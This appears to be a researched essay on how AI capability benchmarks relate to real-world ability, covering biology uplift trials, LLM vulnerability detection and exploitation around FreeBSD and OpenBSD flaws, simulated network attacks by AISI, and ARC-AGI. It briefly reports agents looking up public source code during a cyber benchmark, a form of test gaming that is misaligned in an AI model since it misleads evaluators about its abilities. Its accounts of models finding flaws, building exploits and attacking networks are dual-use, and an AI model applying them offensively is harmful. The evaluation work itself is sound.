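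Those two results are close to the actual scores of virologists and recent models. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) gives the expert average as 22.2%. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use any resource except language models and colleagues. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 did better than 94% of experts on questions in their own specialties. *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, which compared 27 models, reports that o3 scored about twice as high as the experts on the text-only questions.

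Models have improved since then. SecureBio tested a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 in April 2026, and it scored 52.0%, higher than every expert who had taken the test. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* reports a score of about 54% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Models with published weights perform at a similar level. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, compares 13 of them on the 107 text-only questions in a revised version of the test. GLM-5.2 scored highest, at 56.4%, and Reflection's own model, Beam, scored 52%. Experts scored 21.1% on the same questions. These results are not directly comparable with SecureBio's, which include the questions with images.

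Recall is a less obvious worry here than with MMLU or SWE-bench, because the VCT's answers are not public. But it is unclear what the test measures, since practising virologists get fewer than a quarter of the questions right. A high score therefore can't be necessary for laboratory work. An experiment is needed to find out whether it is enough to help a beginner do such work.

### A trial with 153 novices

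In the summer of 2025, the research organisation Active Site recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and randomly divided them into two groups. The 77 people in one group could use language models and the internet, while the 76 in the other could use only the internet. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results.

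Participants came to a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They received goals and safety training but no protocols, and the staff did not teach them the techniques. They had to choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones.

The five tasks together represented the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants had to use a pipette accurately, keep cells alive and growing, assemble pieces of DNA, produce a virus that researchers use as a tool, and measure RNA. Hong and colleagues decided in advance that the main result would be the share of participants who completed the three middle tasks, which they called the core sequence.

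The assisted group could use any of the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. These included Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 at the start, and GPT-5 from August. The models ran without safety classifiers, which block dangerous requests, so such blocking can't explain a weak result. Everyone had four hours of training in using language models before random assignment. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

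Four people in the assisted group (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). This difference was not statistically significant, and neither was the difference on any single task, though the assisted group had the higher success rate on four of the five tasks.

The clearest sign of help was in growing cells, where 68.8% of the assisted group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group. This difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (P = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended nearly all the sessions, the difference was significant, at 79.7% compared with 62.5%. That comparison is weaker evidence because it excludes people who dropped out and is one of many that Hong and colleagues made. The assisted group also finished the cell-growing task about six days earlier.

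Hong and colleagues then split the tasks that followed pipetting into 22 smaller steps. For 21 of them, a larger share of the assisted group reached the step. Language models seem to have helped people get started and make progress, even though this didn't lead to more completions within eight weeks.

### What nine completions can show

Only nine people completed the core sequence. If two more people in the assisted group had finished, that group would have been ahead.

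The language model group's completion rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with language models cutting the completion rate from the internet group's 6.6% to about a quarter of that, or raising it to about 17%.

Hong and colleagues planned for completion rates of 18.8% without language models and 40.4% with them. At the much lower rates they observed, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completion. That doubling would raise a rate of 6.6% to about 12.4%, which means nine or ten completions in the assisted group instead of five.

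Before seeing the results, biology experts and superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the assisted group would finish. The assisted group's actual rate of 5.2% is very hard to reconcile with that prediction. The forecasters clearly overestimated how many novices would finish, but their estimate of how much language models would help could still be right, because the predicted ratio between the groups, 27/12 = 2.25, is inside the confidence interval.

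Hong and colleagues also fitted a statistical model that combined the results of all five tasks and allowed for differences in skill between participants. It estimates that language models multiply the success rate on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability that they help at all. The upper limit is the same as in the raw comparison by coincidence, since here it refers to a single task and not to the whole sequence. For the core sequence, the estimated multiplier is 1.32.

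These estimates suggest a modest benefit and make a very large one unlikely for these models and users. They are less reliable than estimates from a planned analysis, because Hong and colleagues chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished. Forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* expected the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak to double if a future trial found a fivefold improvement.

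### Between a correct answer and a finished procedure

A VCT question describes the problem in an expert's words and lists the possible explanations. A novice in the lab first has to notice that something has gone wrong and work out which details matter. After asking the model, the novice must judge whether its advice makes sense and then carry it out by hand.

The trial produced some evidence about each of these steps. Photographs can help a model troubleshoot an experiment, but 40% of the assisted group never uploaded one. People who used the models more were not significantly more successful at growing cells, so access was not the only obstacle. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, perhaps because watching someone is an easier way to learn how to handle cells or what healthy ones look like.

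Many participants also could not tell when a model was wrong. In the DNA assembly task, the models often suggested incorrect sequences and materials. A molecular biologist would probably have caught many of these mistakes. The assisted group submitted its first requests for materials sooner than the internet group, but its requests were correct about as often.

Lack of manual skill was not always the main obstacle. More than half of the internet group managed to grow cells, which Hong and colleagues had expected to be hard because it depends on touch and a trained eye. DNA assembly was much harder than expected, although an important part of it is analysing sequences on a computer. The VCT leaves out general molecular biology, so it does not cover much of what went wrong in DNA assembly.

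Newer models might therefore help more with DNA assembly, even if novices' manual skills stay the same. On SecureBio's separate test of molecular biology, the pre-release GPT-5.5 scored 56.2%, again higher than every expert who took it. But that test has the same limitation as the VCT, because its questions are already well formed and nobody has to carry out the answers.

The missing steps can hide a real benefit. Suppose a novice finishes a task only if they get usable advice and then carry it out successfully, and they have a 10% chance of carrying it out. Doubling the chance of getting usable advice from 45% to 90% would raise the chance of finishing from 4.5% to 9%. A trial with about 75 people in each group would probably not detect that difference.

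### Novices at a computer

Language models helped novices much more when the work was on a computer. Zhang and colleagues asked people with no training in biology to answer questions from eight sets of biology tasks, and gave them up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Some could use several language models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, while the others had only the internet.

Access to the models multiplied accuracy by about three and a half, from about 5% to over 17%. The figure of 4.16 in Zhang and colleagues' paper is an odds ratio, but they describe it as 4.16 times more accurate, and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, repeats the phrase. The odds of a correct answer are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, and multiplying odds of 5 to 95 by 4.16 gives an accuracy of about 18%.

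The table sets some of these results beside those of the laboratory trial.

| Task | Internet only | With language models |
|---|---|---|
| Core laboratory sequence (Hong and colleagues) | 6.6% | 5.2% |
| Growing cells (Hong and colleagues) | 55.3% | 68.8% |
| VCT questions (Zhang and colleagues) | 5.1% | 27.7% |
| Questions on human pathogens (Zhang and colleagues) | 10.4% | 41.3% |
| Long virology task, key paper supplied (Zhang and colleagues) | 58.2% | 53.4% |

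The two studies used many of the same models, so stronger models can't explain the difference. The review suggests that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical laboratory work. The core sequence exaggerates the contrast because participants had to succeed at three tasks to count as successful. Growing cells is a fairer comparison, with an odds ratio of about 1.8, still well below 4.16.

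The task in the last row of the table is the only computer task where the models brought no benefit. Zhang and colleagues gave all the participants the scientific paper on which the task was based, and they suggest that this turned the task from finding the right literature into interpreting it. If so, language models may help novices largely by giving them quick access to the right source, and they help less when novices already have it. The evidence for this is weak, though, because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions for the task and some models refused to help with it.

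Novices with language models also beat the expert average on the VCT, 27.7% to 22.2%. That doesn't make them as capable as virologists, because language models answer this kind of question well and a participant could do well by copying the model's answer. Only ten people, all from non-scientific backgrounds, worked on the written questions, and they knew whether they had a model.

Many novices would have scored higher by copying a model's answers. On a test of molecular biology, the novices with language models scored 25.3%, while a model working alone scored 49.2%. The novices clearly outperformed the models on only one set, Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult questions from many fields. A few participants had found its questions online, and the researchers stopped collecting data on it early, so the novices' advantage may partly come from looking up answers.

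In medicine, too, people using a model have failed to match its performance. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) cites a preregistered randomised trial by Bean, Payne and colleagues, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026, in which members of the public used language models as medical assistants. The models did well alone, but the people using them did not. A patient who leaves out an important symptom, for example, may get advice that is reasonable for the symptoms described but wrong for their condition. Medical decisions like these need no manual skill, so the difficulty of handling cells and equipment can't be the only reason a model's score overstates its practical help.

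### A planning exercise with 2026 models

Reflection ran a small trial before it released Beam. Twenty people without scientific training had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing a historical pandemic virus. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, another open model. An expert graded the plans, and nobody did any laboratory work.

Nine of the ten people with Beam scored zero, as did eight of the ten with Kimi K3. The Beam group averaged 0.4 and the Kimi group 6.6, but one Kimi user scored 56, about 85% of that group's total. The difference was not statistically significant. Beam had scored 52% on the text-only VCT questions and Kimi K3 50.5%, both far above the experts, so this is another case where most novices did not become competent with help from a high-scoring model.

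Reflection concluded that neither model offers novices material uplift. The trial can't support this because it had no group working without a model, and so no baseline for measuring uplift. The participant who scored 56 matters more for security than the average, since a single capable person could do harm. Beam's low scores may also partly reflect refusals. In a separate test, it refused 64.6% of high-risk biology requests, while Kimi K3 refused no more than 35.9%.

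### How far the trial results reach

One reading of this evidence is that benchmark scores greatly overstate practical help. In mid-2025, novices with access to models that beat most virologists on the VCT completed the core sequence no more often than people with a search engine. The trial was also easier than real life in some ways, because participants had a fully equipped laboratory, did not have to obtain materials from suppliers, and never had to combine the tasks into one continuous project.

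The trial probably also understates how much language models can help people now. Four new frontier models came out while it was running. Participants could work on the tasks for only four hours a day and had little training in using models well. Software built specially for biology might have prevented some of the errors in DNA assembly. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

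The choice of novices also matters. *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that help for experts is more important than help for novices and will come sooner. Experts can ask precise questions, spot errors and do the bench work, so they already have most of what the novices lacked. OpenAI's *Accelerating biological research in the wet lab* reports that GPT-5 made a DNA-copying procedure 79 times as efficient in work with a biosecurity start-up. This is OpenAI's own account of one procedure, but it suggests that the same kind of model can help specialists much more than novices.

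The two readings are compatible. The trial is good evidence that a VCT score above the experts' did not mean a large benefit for untrained people in mid-2025. It is much weaker evidence about models that now score above 50%, or about experienced users. Extending its result to them assumes that the missing steps are just as hard to overcome with a better model, and the errors in DNA assembly suggest that at least one of those steps may not be.

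New trials could settle this, but they take a long time. The earlier trial took a team of four more than a year, while developers often have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. Cost is a smaller obstacle. According to METR's post, a personal account by one of the researchers who ran the trial, it cost $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million to build the VCT and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, another biology benchmark.

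The post therefore proposes running trials about twice a year to calibrate the benchmarks, and using the benchmarks to test individual models in between. This depends on the developer being able to tighten a model's safeguards if a later trial shows that the model helps more than expected. A developer cannot do that once it has published the weights, as with GLM-5.2 and Beam.

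## Finding a known FreeBSD flaw when shown where to look

Like the virology questions, some cybersecurity tests leave out a step of the real work. The evaluator gives the model only the piece of code that contains a flaw, so the model does not have to search for it.

A dispute over such a test began in April 2026. On 7 April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and gave access only to selected organisations, which would use it to find and fix flaws in important software. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reported in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* that the model had found a 17-year-old flaw in the operating system FreeBSD that could give an attacker complete control of some servers. After a single request, the model scanned hundreds of files over several hours and then produced a working exploit, a program that takes advantage of a flaw. It also found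 a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

Carlini and colleagues looked for unknown flaws partly because a model may reproduce a known one from memory. If nobody has reported a flaw, the training data can't include a description of it. FreeBSD's notice of 26 March credited Carlini "using Claude" but did not name the version, so critics wondered which model had found the FreeBSD flaw. In a hostile post, *FreeBSD CVE-2026-4747 Log Suggests Mythos is a Marketing Trick*, flyingpenguin accepts that Carlini has since confirmed it was Mythos Preview.

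Within two days of the announcement, the security company AISLE replied that much cheaper models could do a large part of the same analysis. Both companies had a commercial interest in the argument. Anthropic sells access to its models and benefits if people think Mythos Preview can do what other models can't. AISLE sells a system that finds and fixes flaws and can run on many models, so it benefits if people think the system matters more than the model.

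### Eight models and one function

In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, AISLE's founder, Stanislav Fort, gave eight cheaper models the function that contains the FreeBSD flaw. He also told them that the function handles network data and identified the value that comes from outside. Each model answered once, without tools, and all eight flagged the flaw. The smallest uses 3.6 billion parameters at a time and cost $0.11 per million tokens.

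The OpenBSD flaw was much harder. Only GPT-OSS-120b recovered the full explanation, although the prompt hinted at what to consider. Kimi K2 recovered part of it. Qwen3 32B, which had correctly rated the FreeBSD flaw as critical, described the OpenBSD code as secure.

Memory probably doesn't explain the FreeBSD result, because DeepSeek R1 and both GPT-OSS models came out in 2025, before anyone had disclosed the flaw.

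Fort says the results are an upper bound on what these models could do if they had to scan a whole codebase. He argues that the test is still relevant because any good system narrows the search before it analyses the code in detail. Anthropic's system did this too. It ranked files by how likely they were to contain flaws and started a separate agent on each. But Mythos Preview did the ranking itself, and each agent had to search a file and could run the program to test suspected flaws.

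Others cited the test without Fort's caveats. The Schneier on Security blog post *Mythos and Cybersecurity* claimed that AISLE had replicated many of Anthropic's published examples with smaller, cheaper models. AISLE had shown that the models could recognise a flaw in code that someone had already picked out.

AISLE measured detection recall, the share of real flaws that a detector finds, on isolated code. Securing an operating system also requires a detector that can find the right place in millions of lines, avoid flagging sound code and prove that a suspected flaw is real.

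### Searching a whole file

In *Needles and haystacks* (2026), Semgrep, which sells code-scanning software, tested how much narrowing the search helps. Five models looked for the FreeBSD flaw eight times each, first in the whole file and then in the function alone. The table shows in how many runs each of four of these models named the right function as its main finding.

| Model | Whole file | Function alone |
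|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 0 of 8 | 7 of 8 |

Opus 4.6 mentioned the right function in seven of its whole-file runs, but only after naming a different problem. The fifth model, DeepSeek R1, never found the flaw when given the whole file, and Semgrep's text and table give different results for it on the function alone.

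Semgrep concludes that finding a flaw is far harder than verifying one. It also says that AISLE's prompts described how the flaws worked, which seems more accurate for the OpenBSD prompt than for the FreeBSD one. Semgrep has a commercial interest in this comparison, since its products use conventional tools to narrow the search before a model sees the code. But the gap between the two columns is too large to be due to chance.

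Searching for a flaw also costs much more than recognising one. Carlini and colleagues spent just under $20,000 on a thousand runs over OpenBSD. The run that found the 27-year-old flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run it would be. A test on isolated code skips this search because the testers already know where the flaw is.

### The same function after the fix

After Fort published his results, Chase Brower, a reader, gave the repaired version of the FreeBSD function to GPT-OSS-20b, and the model still reported a vulnerability. Fort then ran both versions through the models again, three times each, and added the results to his post.

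| Model | Flagged the flawed version | Cleared the patched version |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120b | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Codestral 2508 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| GPT-OSS-20b | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Kimi K2 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

These six models flagged the flawed version in all 18 runs and the patched version in 12 of 18. A program that always answered "vulnerable" would do just as well on the flawed version, so the original eight-out-of-eight result is weak evidence that the models understood the flaw. Only GPT-OSS-120b told the two versions apart every time. Fort acknowledges that his prompt probably encouraged the models to look for vulnerabilities.

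Researchers had seen this weakness before. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Identify and Reason About Security Vulnerabilities (Yet?)* (2023) tested eight leading models, and all had high false-alarm rates and flagged patched code as still vulnerable. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises later work with PrimeVul, a dataset that pairs each flawed function with its patched version. Models rarely judged both versions correctly.

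Fort had also tested more than 25 models on a short program that looks vulnerable but is not. Some small models got it right, while many larger and more expensive ones did not. Anthropic's newer models pass. The program comes from a well-known set of exercises that Fort thinks is almost certainly in the large models' training data. If he is right, many models were trained on the program and still got it wrong, so training on a test item does not always raise a score.

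### How false alarms add up

A detector's false-alarm rate is the share of sound functions that it reports as flawed. Even a low rate can produce an unmanageable number of reports, because most code is sound. If π is the share of functions that are flawed, R is detection recall and f is the false-alarm rate, then

precision = R·π / [R·π + f·(1 − π)].

Suppose a codebase has 10,000 functions, five of them flawed, and the detector finds all five.

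| False-alarm rate | False reports | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | about 1,000 | 0.5% |
| 1% | about 100 | 4.8% |
| 0.1% | about 10 | 33% |

All three detectors have a detection recall of 100%, so a test on flawed functions alone could not distinguish them. A reviewer would have to read about 200 reports for each real flaw with the first detector and three with the last. A detector that found only three of the five flaws but had a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would still have a precision of 23%. Most maintainers would probably prefer it to the first detector, which found all five but raised 1,000 false alarms.

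Current models can have false-alarm rates well above 10%. *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (2026) tested models on roughly equal numbers of flawed and sound samples. The general-purpose models' false-alarm rates ranged from 15.3% for Codex 5.3 to 45.8% for Gemini 3 Flash. The paper's own specialised model, which it promotes, had a rate of 9.7%.

Codex 5.3 had 85% precision and 82% recall on that test. If it flagged flawed and sound code as often as it did there, its precision on the 10,000 functions would be 0.27%. The real figure could be much higher, because the sound samples in a benchmark may look more suspicious than ordinary code. AISLE's patched function may also look more suspicious, because it differs from the flawed one only by its fix.

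Detectors also raise false alarms on real projects. *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (2026) tested detectors on 265 known flaws and on real projects. Many specialised detectors had high rates of false alarms on the real projects. General-purpose agents found the largest share of the known flaws and produced fewer warnings, but some of their warnings were also false.

Requiring a detector to confirm each flaw it reports can reduce false alarms. Mythos Preview could run the program with a tool that detects memory errors, so a crash confirmed that the flaw was real. When Carlini and colleagues used this method with the earlier Opus 4.6, all 112 of its reports to the makers of Firefox were correct. They acknowledge that they lose this near-perfect test for logic errors, such as a missing permission check, because those errors do not crash the program.

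### AISLE's full scanner

AISLE responded to the criticism by building a simple scanner and running it on whole files. Fort describes its three stages in *System Over Model*: a cheap model writes a briefing on each file, a second call looks for flaws using worked examples, and several rounds of review discard doubtful reports. The scanner can search the project's text but does not run code.

Three models, GPT-OSS-20b, GPT-OSS-120b and Qwen3 32B, were in both of AISLE's tests of the FreeBSD flaw. With the isolated function, they flagged the flaw in all nine runs and cleared the patched version in five of nine. With the scanner and the whole file, they found the flaw in six of nine runs and cleared the patched version in eight of nine. They therefore missed the flaw more often with the scanner but raised fewer false alarms. However, AISLE seems to have counted a patched run as correct if the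 scanner did not report this particular flaw, whatever else it reported in the file.

These whole-file results are much better than Semgrep's, even though Semgrep used stronger models. The harness is probably the reason, since Semgrep asked only for the vulnerability in the file, while AISLE's prompts explained which kinds of memory errors to look for. But AISLE wrote its prompts after the flaw was public, so it may have unintentionally fitted them to the known answer.

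In a stronger test, AISLE looked for flaws that nobody knew about. It ran the scanner on about 35,000 FreeBSD files with GPT-5.4 nano, OpenAI's cheapest GPT-5.4 model. Hundreds of reports passed the automatic review, and people examined the top 30 to 40 with help from coding assistants. A FreeBSD maintainer confirmed one bug and was preparing a fix. The security team was still investigating another, a memory error about 26 years old. AISLE spent under $100 on model calls for all its experiments that weekend.

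The new bugs are good evidence that a cheap model in a suitable system can find real flaws without being shown where to look. We can't tell from them what share of FreeBSD's flaws the scanner found, or how many of the unread reports were false. To find the original flaw in such a scan, the system would also have had to rank it among the few dozen reports that people read, and Fort doesn't report testing this. He expects the scanner to miss many of the flaws AISLE had already found in the encryption library OpenSSL, and he reports no success with the OpenBSD flaw.

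Vidoc Security had more success with stronger public models, which planned how to split the files and then examined the pieces. According to a summary of its test, *Public Models Reproduce Key Anthropic Mythos Vulns*, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 each found the FreeBSD flaw in all three runs, but only Opus 4.6 found the OpenBSD flaw. AISLE later built a benchmark, *HoF-Bench* (2026), entirely from flaws it had found and published, so a high score would be weak evidence that a model can find other kinds.

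### An independent rerun on about 50 files

clearbluejar's *System Over Model, Tested* ran AISLE's scanner on the part of FreeBSD that contains the flaw, about 50 files and 20,000 lines. The author, who sells a course on this kind of work, used two models that can run on a single consumer graphics card.

At first, both models seemed to fail. Gemma 4 31B hallucinated a safety check that was not in the code and dismissed the flaw. The scanner kept 30 of its other reports, but when the author checked them against the code, only one described a real defect, unrelated to the known flaw, for a precision of 3.3%. GPT-OSS-20b detected the flaw, but the review rounds gave conflicting results and the scanner dropped it. Nearly all of the 21 reports the scanner kept from this model were also false.

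Repeating the scan changed the result for detection. Gemma found the flaw in all 17 further runs on the file, and GPT-OSS-20b's report survived review in 11 of 14 further attempts. The models could find the flaw, but a user would have had to pick it out from many false reports.

The author then added a stage in which the same model checks whether an attacker could reach the suspected error. This cut Gemma's 30 reports to five and GPT-OSS-20b's 21 to four. Because the famous flaw was not among Gemma's 30 reports, the author tested it separately, and the new stage kept it in all five runs. The result is promising, but the test was small and does not show how often the stage would discard other real flaws.

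At Gemma's original rate, FreeBSD's 35,000 files would yield about 21,000 reports. AISLE had only hundreds left from a scan of that size. The two scans used different models. Models may also flag code that handles network requests more often than other code, so a false-alarm rate measured on one part of a project may not apply to the rest.

### Results that change between runs

Gemma's first scan would have led a user to believe that the file was clean. *Silent Failures in LLM Vulnerability Detection*, a paper from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, studied this problem by testing each of 50 models ten times on each of 50 publicly known flaws, for a total of 25,000 trials. The best model would find, on average, 26.7 of the 50 flaws in a single pass.

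The paper's test flaws were chosen because models find them on some runs and miss them on others, so 26.7 out of 50 does not estimate how often models find ordinary flaws. It does show how misleading a single run can be on flaws of this type.

If a model finds a flaw with chance q on each independent run, its chance of finding it at least once in k runs is

1 − (1 − q)ᵏ.

If q were fixed at 0.5, five runs would miss the flaw 3% of the time. But the paper found that results varied more than a fixed q predicts, because the chance of success varies. It measures this variation with a parameter κ of about 6.8. Under the usual definition of κ, and with the same average chance of 0.5, five runs would miss about 8% of such flaws.

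Scanning repeatedly with the best single-pass model cost $41 to reach at least an 80% chance of finding 45 of the 50 flaws, while a mixture of cheap models reached the same chance for less than $1.

This favours AISLE's argument for using many cheap scans, but a target that counts only flaws found leaves out false reports, which repetition also increases. A detector with a false-alarm rate of 1% raises about 100 false alarms on 10,000 functions in one run. If its mistakes are independent between runs and the user accepts a report from any of five runs, the total rises to about 490. Requiring several runs to agree would reduce false alarms but miss some real flaws, as happened with GPT-OSS-20b in clearbluejar's first scan.

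### Checking the reasoning behind correct reports

A model can correctly call a function vulnerable while pointing to an irrelevant line. *Everything You Wanted to Know About LLM-based Vulnerability Detection* (2025) therefore uses another model to check whether each explanation identifies the real cause. Semgrep's *Grounded or Gamed?* (2026) instead changes the code and examines how the reports change.

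Semgrep looked at programs that let one user open another user's data because they do not check who owns it. After a model reports such a flaw, Semgrep's test repairs the code, and the model should no longer report the flaw. In a separate check, the test leaves the flaw in place but renames parts of the code, which should not change the model's report. It also checks whether the model avoids reporting a flaw in safe code that resembles the vulnerable code.

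Five models, including Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, did well on the flaws they reported. They stopped reporting a flaw once it was repaired, and they almost never flagged the safe look-alikes. Between 78% and 100% of their reports remained after renaming. They did much better than most of AISLE's models did on the patched FreeBSD function, perhaps because Semgrep's models scanned a whole project instead of being handed one suspicious function.

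But each scan found only about 15% of the 27 real flaws. All five models found the same four, some found another four, and none found the remaining 19. Semgrep's own system found 21% per scan and recovered two of those 19.

Semgrep concludes that the models reason soundly and are not matching patterns, but one of its observations suggests otherwise. The models found the flaw where users download files, a standard example in tutorials, but missed flaws with the same structure where users open documents or prompts. They may understand the familiar case well enough to notice when someone fixes it, yet still rely on familiarity to find it. A model cannot remember a flaw that nobody has reported, but it may still do best on new flaws that resemble well-known ones.

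The audit covers one project, the hardest of Semgrep's four, so 15% is not a typical detection recall. It also used different harnesses for different models. Mythos itself did no better on this kind of flaw, coming 15th of 17 for detection recall in Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos*. According to a summary by Plushcap, Mythos found 20 of 144 flaws (13.9%) with 80% precision, while Claude Opus 5 had the highest detection recall, 38.2%. Semgrep warns that it graded Mythos differently and ran it in a harness designed to look for many kinds of flaws.

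### Flaws disclosed after the training cutoff

Evaluators can reduce training contamination by testing a model only on flaws that became public after its training cutoff, the date when its training data ends. This takes less work than finding new flaws, because programmers disclose flaws all the time and evaluators can check the model's answers against the fixes.

N-Day-Bench works this way (AI Beat, 2026). Its creator, mufeedvh, writes in *N-Day-Bench* that the test collects new cases from GitHub each month and gives the model the project as it stood just before the fix. The model can run commands to explore the code but does not see the fix. GPT-5.4 led the April ranking with 83.93%, according to Clauday's *N-Day-Bench* (2026).

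Researchers can use the same method to divide an existing benchmark. For each model, *JavaVulBench* (2026) separates flaws published before the model's cutoff, which it may have memorised, from those published afterwards. *PentestEval* (2025) makes a similar comparison. *From Lab to Reality* (2025) uses flaws disclosed from May 2025 onwards and includes each function before and after the fix, so it can also measure false alarms on repaired code.

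There may be too few recent flaws for a fair comparison. In *Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation* (2026), only three distinct flaws came after any model's cutoff. Different agents and models made 16 attempts at them in each setting, but results from three flaws are weak evidence about flaws in general.

Recent flaws may be easier or harder than old ones. A study on predicting which flaws deserve priority, cited by *LLMs for Software Vulnerability Prediction and Prioritization* (2026), found that performance could be higher on items from after the cutoff. Memory can't explain that, so the two groups must have differed in some other way.

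A second model with a later cutoff can help show whether the first model finds fewer of the new flaws because they are harder or because it didn't see them in training. Suppose the first model finds 60% of the old flaws and 50% of the new ones, while the second, which could have seen both groups in training, finds 70% and 66%. The second model's four-point gap suggests that the new flaws are somewhat harder. If the extra difficulty affects both models equally, about six of the first model's ten points need another explanation, such as memory.

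A training cutoff does not stop a model from looking things up during the test. *MobileCybench* (2026) found that agents had tried to look up public source code or versions in 15 of 61 successful runs in one setting. In another case, GPT-5.6 Sol built a working exploit for a flaw that had been public for more than two years before the model's training cutoff. The benchmark's developers count this as evidence that the model can build exploits, but not that it can discover flaws.

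Date restrictions also do not keep a test hard. *ZeroDayBench* tested whether GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.1 could find and repair 22 new critical flaws, and none could do so reliably by itself. By July 2026, newer models had outgrown many fixed tests, including searches for old flaws left out of their training data, according to The Next Web's *AI’s hacking skills are outgrowing the tests built to measure them* (2026).

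### A simulated attack from start to finish

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether models can carry out a whole attack. Taking over its simulated company network, The Last Ones, requires 32 steps, starting with exploring the network. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes how the steps form nine milestones, so evaluators can also measure partial progress.

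AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished six of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 finished three.

The model has to work out for itself which step comes next and which machine to examine, and an early mistake can block every later step. If a model had a 95% chance of completing each step and could not retry, it would finish all 32 steps only 19% of the time. Recognising a flaw in a function someone has picked out would be a small part of this work.

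Ten attempts are too few to measure the improvement between versions precisely. If both versions were equally good, a difference at least as large as three successes against six would occur by chance about 37% of the time. But the newer version also finished a second network, Cooling Tower, in three of ten attempts, which no model had done before.

AISI's networks are easier to attack than many real ones because they have no defenders, the model isn't penalized for setting off alarms, and it starts with access to the network. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself, but can't say whether the model could attack well-defended ones. The test also doesn't measure how well a model finds unknown flaws in mature software such as FreeBSD.

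Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, most of them about building exploits, and put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the earlier trend. It was less conclusive about finding flaws. At 21 major organisations, reports of serious flaws rose to 142% above the 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May, but spending on the search had also risen sharply, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget.

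Epoch AI also thinks that Mythos Preview raises fewer false alarms than earlier models, partly because it can check a suspected flaw by building an exploit. It made only five reports on curl, a heavily audited program. One was a real flaw of low severity, and the other four were false alarms, but five reports take little time to check. Curl's maintainers saw no evidence that Mythos Preview found more than earlier tools had.

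AISLE's results therefore count more against restricting Mythos Preview to keep flaw-finding secret than against restricting it because it is good at exploiting flaws. Fort did not test whether the cheaper models could build a working exploit, and he accepts that this may depend more on having a leading model.

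## ARC-AGI scores before and after a change of format

Cybersecurity evaluators can avoid memorised answers by using newly disclosed flaws, but for most abilities someone has to write new questions and keep them secret. The ARC-AGI benchmarks use such questions. François Chollet introduced the first one in 2019 to test how efficiently a system learns something new, and the ARC Prize Foundation now runs the series.

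In the first two versions, each item is a puzzle made of coloured grids. The test-taker sees a few pairs of grids, works out the rule that turns the first of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. The rule might be to fill in every enclosed area. The puzzles require no language or specialist knowledge, only basic ideas such as objects and symmetry. Version 2, released in March 2025, has rules with more steps. According to the Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), people need about 30 seconds for a version 1 puzzle and 300 for a version 2 puzzle.

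The Foundation publishes some puzzles for practice but bases official scores on others that developers can't see. It also tried to make each puzzle different from the others and from anything on the web. A model should therefore have no answers to the scored puzzles to recall, and memorizing the published ones should help little.

Version 3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with small games. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) calls this the first major change of format since 2019. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells and takes one action per turn, such as pressing a key or clicking on a cell. Nobody explains what the actions do or how to win, so the player must find out by experimenting. Each game has several levels, and later levels build on what the player learned in earlier ones.

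There are 25 public games and two hidden sets of 55 games each. The Foundation uses the "semi-private" set to test commercial models through their developers' servers, which creates a small risk of leaks. It made the hidden games harder than the public ones and gave them mostly different mechanics. It never reports public-set scores on its official ranking. To show why, it released a program that scores 100% on the public games by replaying moves people had made.

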